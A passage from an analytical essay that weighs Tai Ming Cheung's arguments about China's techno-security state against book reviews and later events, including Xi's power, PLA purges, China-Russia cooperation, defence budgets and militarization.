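More recent evidence suggests that the Chinese military is using AI more widely. Bresnick described a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which included requests for AI for use on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Many requests were for small sums on short deadlines, and DeepSeek came up repeatedly. The military seems to be trying out AI cheaply in many places at once, although a request to buy something doesn't show that any unit is using it.

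For the civilian economy, some Americans now fear the opposite of what Ding described. At a hearing that Defense One (2025) covered, a speaker named Hammond imagined the United States building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, and China being the country that "puts it in factories". Hammond argued that America has spent forty years moving into services such as law and finance, whose value AI is about to reduce, while China has kept its factories. Its factories give China more places to use AI, but Ding asks how quickly their owners would adopt it.

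## What did interviewers press him on, and how have his answers held up?

In the July 2022 Talking Policy interview, Lindsay Morgan asked most of the hard questions that Cheung answered on the record. She asked whether China would win, how much depended on Xi, whether the war in Ukraine had changed his argument, and what ordinary Americans stood to lose. The best grounds for doubting his answers come from reviews of the book and from later events.

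### Will China overtake the United States, and when?

Cheung would not make a forecast. On the podcast he repeated the Chinese authorities' expectation that China will begin to overtake the United States as the dominant innovator by mid-century. He warned against assuming that recent progress will continue at the same rate, and thought much would depend on whether the United States could "get its act together".

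The dates in his talks are therefore Beijing's targets. Cheung explained the military goals for 2035 and mid-century in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, a paper for a Japanese defence institute's symposium in December 2021. He judged that China had largely finished an earlier step, mechanising its armed forces by 2020. "Basically" completing their modernisation by 2035 would bring China level with the most advanced defence countries, and the mid-century goal was to overtake the United States.

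Beijing has brought some of its deadlines forward and pushed others back. The five-year plan for 2021–25 moved key parts of the military programme from 2035 to 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The long-term stage of the civilian innovation strategy, which was to end in 2030, now runs to 2035. That extension fits Cheung's view that original innovation is slow.

It will be hard to tell whether China has met these targets, because nobody has published a threshold for "basically" modern, and Cheung wrote in his May 2025 brief on militarization that Beijing keeps the 2027 goals deliberately vague. Output is easier to count, and he cited an American admiral's estimate that Chinese yards build two submarines and six warships a year, while American yards build 1.4 submarines and 1.8 warships. China's nuclear stockpile grew from about 180 warheads when Xi took power to more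 than 600 in 2024.

NSI reported in 2023 that Cheung thought China would have to put quality ahead of quantity. According to an assessment that The Republic of Agora (2026) reposted in January, China still could not produce a certified jet engine or compete in high-end machine tools.

Cheung gave a more useful answer in print a few weeks after the podcast, setting out conditions that an outsider can check, unlike a date. In *The Grand Race for Techno-Security Leadership*, Cheung and Mahnken (2022) wrote that the United States could keep its lead, though a shrinking one, if it revived its partnerships with private firms and foreign allies. They noted that the Pentagon's share of the world's research spending had fallen from 36 percent in 1960 to 3.6 percent. China, they wrote, would need to coordinate the state and the market better and follow through on military-civil fusion.

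Richard Bitzinger, who reviewed the book for *The China Quarterly* in 2023, called the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, a classic example of the SAMI model. If he is right, the United States can also mobilise from the top when frightened enough, and the choice of model may matter less than how frightened each government is. Morgan did not raise this difficulty, but Cheung had partly allowed for it in *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance* (2022), where he wrote that the divide between the statist and anti-statist models was "not completely black and white".

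### Is Xi's power the gravest risk?

Morgan reminded Cheung that his book calls the open-ended concentration of power in Xi the gravest risk to the techno-security state, and to China generally. She asked how much China's ambitions depended on Xi.

Cheung said that from the late 1980s to the early 2010s China had transferred power peacefully, which is rare for an authoritarian state, under an unwritten rule that leaders step down after two five-year terms. Xi was about to break that rule. Staying on would bring stability for a while and give him time to impose a clear strategic vision. But Xi's power also made his leadership "like an echo chamber". The people around him knew he was ruthless and were careful what they said, and few institutions could stop a mistake. Cheung cited Mao, who died in office after years of stagnation, as a warning.

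Xi took his third term that October. In his symposium paper, Cheung had treated the same concentration of power as an asset. He wrote that officials would carry out the innovation strategy vigorously because it was so clearly Xi's own, and that the end of term limits in 2018 would help it last longer. The two judgements are compatible, because a leader who stays in power for decades can protect bad programmes as well as good ones.

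Bitzinger thought Xi's efforts to control everything could "severely retard innovation" and discourage technical risk-taking, particularly in AI, robotics and new kinds of microelectronics. This has not happened in AI so far, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. But private companies built many of those models, so they are weak evidence of how Xi's control affects state laboratories.

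The armed forces are a better place to look for limits to Xi's control. Cheung wrote in 2025 that Xi's permanent anti-corruption campaign had removed hundreds of generals, and described it as a tool for achieving complete obedience. Early in 2026 Beijing announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, its top operational commander. An analysis in China Leadership Monitor concluded that absolute party leadership over the army "remains elusive even for Xi". Taylor Fravel, an MIT specialist on the Chinese military, went further in Ruwitch's NPR report, *China's top generals under investigation as country's leader clears out ranks*. He took an editorial in the army's newspaper to mean that the two men had been defying Xi.

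If Fravel is right, Xi seems to have trouble getting his orders carried out as well as trouble hearing bad news, since a leader surrounded by yes-men should not need to remove his two top commanders for defiance. Each purge also gives the surviving officers another reason to keep quiet. But the historian Rana Mitter told The Harvard Independent that turmoil in the high command made an immediate plan for a confrontation over Taiwan less likely.

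The purges also strengthen a complaint by Manoj Karki, a graduate student at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. Karki wrote in a review that some readers would find Cheung too ready to assume the top-down approach will keep succeeding, and that the book covers corruption and bureaucratic inefficiency only briefly.

### Did the war in Ukraine change the book?

Cheung had finished writing the book before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When Morgan asked whether the war changed his findings, Cheung joked that the book was "completely obsolete, of course" and that listeners would have to wait for the next one.

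He then defended it by saying that the book was about political economy, meaning how a country's economy, technology and type of government contribute to its power. He thought the economic side of the war was very important, and added that few people were asking whether Russia's domestic system could support the war. He said China's main issue was keeping its distance from Russia, and that there was also a lot of concern about Taiwan.

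China did not keep much distance from Russia. In May 2025 Cheung wrote that Beijing had avoided taking sides in public while giving Moscow "ample dual-use technological and industrial assistance". CEPA, a Washington think tank, described China as a "crucial, irreplaceable enabler" of the Russian war effort as of early 2025.

In his Baylor lecture that spring, Cheung called the relationship an "opportunistic entente", an understanding short of an alliance. Snyder reported him as saying that the war helps China by diverting Western attention and resources, but that Russia is of limited technological and economic use as a partner. Cheung said China sees the war as a short-term problem, and he expected the two countries to re-engage without limits once it ended and to draw even closer if the United States stepped up its competition with China.

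"Limited use" now looks like an understatement on the military side. Wishnick argues in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy* that the war has raised Russia's value to China, especially because Russian forces have learned to fight on a battlefield full of drones. In *China-Russia military cooperation targeting Taiwan could link European and Asia-Pacific*, Soong discussed a contract under which Russia would equip and train a Chinese air battalion, with Taiwan in mind. The two countries are still not formal allies, but Soong thought the plans brought them slightly closer to an alliance.

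Cheung's description of the relationship as opportunistic has held up better than his timing. China is trading industrial goods for Russian equipment and combat experience, which is clearly opportunistic. But he expected the two countries to grow closer after the war, and their militaries did so during it.

### Is the threat exaggerated?

Cheung raised this question himself at the end of the podcast, when he estimated that the techno-security state makes up less than 10 percent of China's gross domestic product (GDP) and that the rest is harmless.

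The figure has varied. In 2025 Cheung put the "techno-security burden" at 5 to 6 percent of GDP for China and 6 to 7 percent for the United States, citing his 2022 book for the Chinese estimate. A review of the book, The China Project's *China is the U.S.’s techno-security bogeyman*, gave 3.5 percent for China and about 6 percent for the United States. Both comparisons put the US burden higher. The Chinese estimates most likely differ because they count different sets of organisations. The 2025 figure covers organisations devoted mainly to national security and a wider group with a secondary role in it, so 3.5 percent may cover only the first group, and "less than 10 percent" may have been a safe upper limit for a radio audience.

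However, a country that spends a small share of its output on security can still be a large threat, because it may have plenty left to spend. Cheung called the 5 to 6 percent "affordable and sustainable on a long-term basis", which should give a rival little reassurance. China's shipyards outbuilt America's even though China spent a smaller share of its output on security.

The claim about the other 90 percent is weaker still, because military-civil fusion is meant to draw on ordinary companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of "Chinese military companies", which now has more than 100 names, according to China National News' *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's Chinese military company list*. These listings don't prove Cheung wrong, because a firm can qualify through links to a government ministry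 or a state scheme for promising manufacturers, without making anything for the army.

Cheung is critical of measures this broad. According to The China Project, he wrote in the book that the American response was like "wielding a sledgehammer to fix an errant nail", and that military-civil fusion had become a "boogeyman" in Washington. He called blacklisting Chinese institutions useful but limited, since they are good at hiding who they are. The US Department of Defense, which funded the research for the book, may not have welcomed this criticism.

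The reviewers drew opposite lessons. The China Project's reviewer thought that China's techno-security state was modest and the American picture of it overblown. Bitzinger found it "potentially sinister" and thought that even partial success could seriously challenge American primacy. Cheung's evidence supports both, because he describes a large ambition and a poor record of carrying it out. Chinese specialists, for example, tend to spend their whole careers inside one closed system of institutions, so few can move between civilian and defence work. Washington exaggerates if it treats military-civil fusion as finished, but it would also be a mistake to assume that fusion will stay as weak as Cheung found it.

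### What would rivalry cost ordinary people?

Morgan asked whose lives would get better and whose would get worse if China became the leading techno-security power. Cheung named no winners. He said that in the 1990s and 2000s people could buy the best products from anywhere in the world. Now the United States and China were moving towards a partial decoupling of their technology and trade, and other countries increasingly had to pick sides. If Chinese companies made the best phones, Americans would not be able to get them. They would have less choice and pay more, and defence budgets would rise. He expected this to be normal for "the next decade or two".

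He was right about defence budgets. The Trump administration promised to raise American defence spending from $850 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2026. In May 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for 2027, citing the need to counter China, according to CounterPunch's *Tech Race, Resource Wars, and the Cost of Militarization* (2026), an opinion piece against the increase. European budgets have risen too, but mainly because of Russia.

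The United States was already spending money on military competition with China when Cheung spoke. Costs of War's *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China* (2026) estimates that this spending totaled about $3.4 trillion between 2012 and 2024, or $260 billion a year, which is nearly $800 a year for each American. The estimate depends on deciding which spending was aimed at China, which is difficult because the same ship can be sent to Taiwan or the Gulf.

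His point about prices is harder to judge. He offered no figure, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were pushing prices up at the same time.

Cheung also discussed the cost of decoupling on the podcast without giving part of his own analysis. In a brief published eleven days earlier, he wrote that decoupling hurts both countries in ordinary trade but would hurt China far more in the techno-security sphere, because China gains more from access to the other side's technology. This is the main reason an American government might accept higher prices.

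### From techno-security to militarization

By 2025 Cheung was talking less about whether China could out-innovate the United States and more about whether it was preparing for war. His fullest freely available statement on the subject is the May 2025 brief, since The Wire China interview is behind a paywall.

In it he traced the change to the early 2020s. In May 2023 Xi told national security officials to adopt "extreme thinking". Xi did not explain the phrase, but Chinese analysts connect it with preparing for wartime. In December 2024 fourteen ministries issued a plan to keep communications working in "extreme circumstances". Four officials with close ties to the defence industry joined the Politburo in 2022, making up nearly a fifth of its members, the industry's largest share ever. Cheung calls National Strategic Integration, the successor to military-civil fusion, a "bigger, bolder,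 and broader undertaking".

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. China might have promoted the defence executives because it wanted experienced managers for its technology programmes, without expecting a war. Cheung also called National Strategic Integration a "black box" about which China has published very little. The production of ships and warheads is stronger evidence.

The war in Ukraine, which he had joked about in 2022, became central to the explanation. Russia expected to win quickly and invaded without putting its economy on a war footing, then had to do so during a long war. China saw the results up close because it was supplying Russian industry. Cheung wrote that Chinese policymakers concluded that a country has to prepare well in advance.

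Cheung addressed whether preparing for war makes war more likely by citing comparative studies, which found that militarised states go to war more often than civilian regimes. That pattern doesn't show that arming causes war, because a state that expects to be attacked will arm, and may end up fighting, because of that threat. *China is Militarizing* (Cheung, 2025), a shorter version of the brief, put more weight on militarism, the belief that war is normal or even desirable. Cheung saw that belief spreading in China, both in blockbuster films and in disputed waters, and warned of a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He still judged China's use of force so far to be limited and cautious.

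Before Cheung spoke of a "new Cold War" in his Baylor lecture, he had written in a 2022 book chapter that the invasion of Ukraine had plunged the world into a "fully-fledged Cold War". At Baylor he said that the first Cold War was ideological and military, while the present rivalry is geostrategic, economic and technological, with no clear line between economic security, national security and innovation.

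Cheung's account of militarization mostly extends his 2022 argument. China put security first after 2012, began protecting its economy from foreign pressure in 2018, and then started preparing that economy for war. But in his earlier writing, Xi worried most about threats at home, whereas the 2025 brief is mostly about an armed conflict with an outside enemy. Cheung had also told podcast listeners that 90 percent of the economy was harmless commerce, while the brief describes the mobilisation of the whole economy. He has not measured how far this mobilisation has gone. The brief's figure of 5 to 6 percent comes from the 2022 book, so it predates most of what the brief describes.

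Cheung also did not resolve a tension between militarization and the techno-security state, which depends on growth and new technology. He says China's first militarization, from 1949 to the early 1980s, crippled its economy and left it well behind the developed world. Xi could damage the system Cheung described in 2022 if he takes militarization far enough.

Cheung says the shift from development to security began when Xi took power in 2012, and that no single shock caused it. Pei, another scholar of Chinese politics, places the shift after the trade war of 2018 in *China's Emerging Grand Strategy*. If Pei is right, American pressure did more to create the techno-security state than Cheung thinks, and Washington has more influence over what happens next.

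Cheung expected militarization to speed up over the following decade. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) lends his forecast some support because it found Beijing more pessimistic about the world than before. It also said China might pull back in the Western Pacific while it tries to stabilise its economy. That would not necessarily contradict Cheung's forecast, since a government can pull back abroad while it continues to prepare for war at home.
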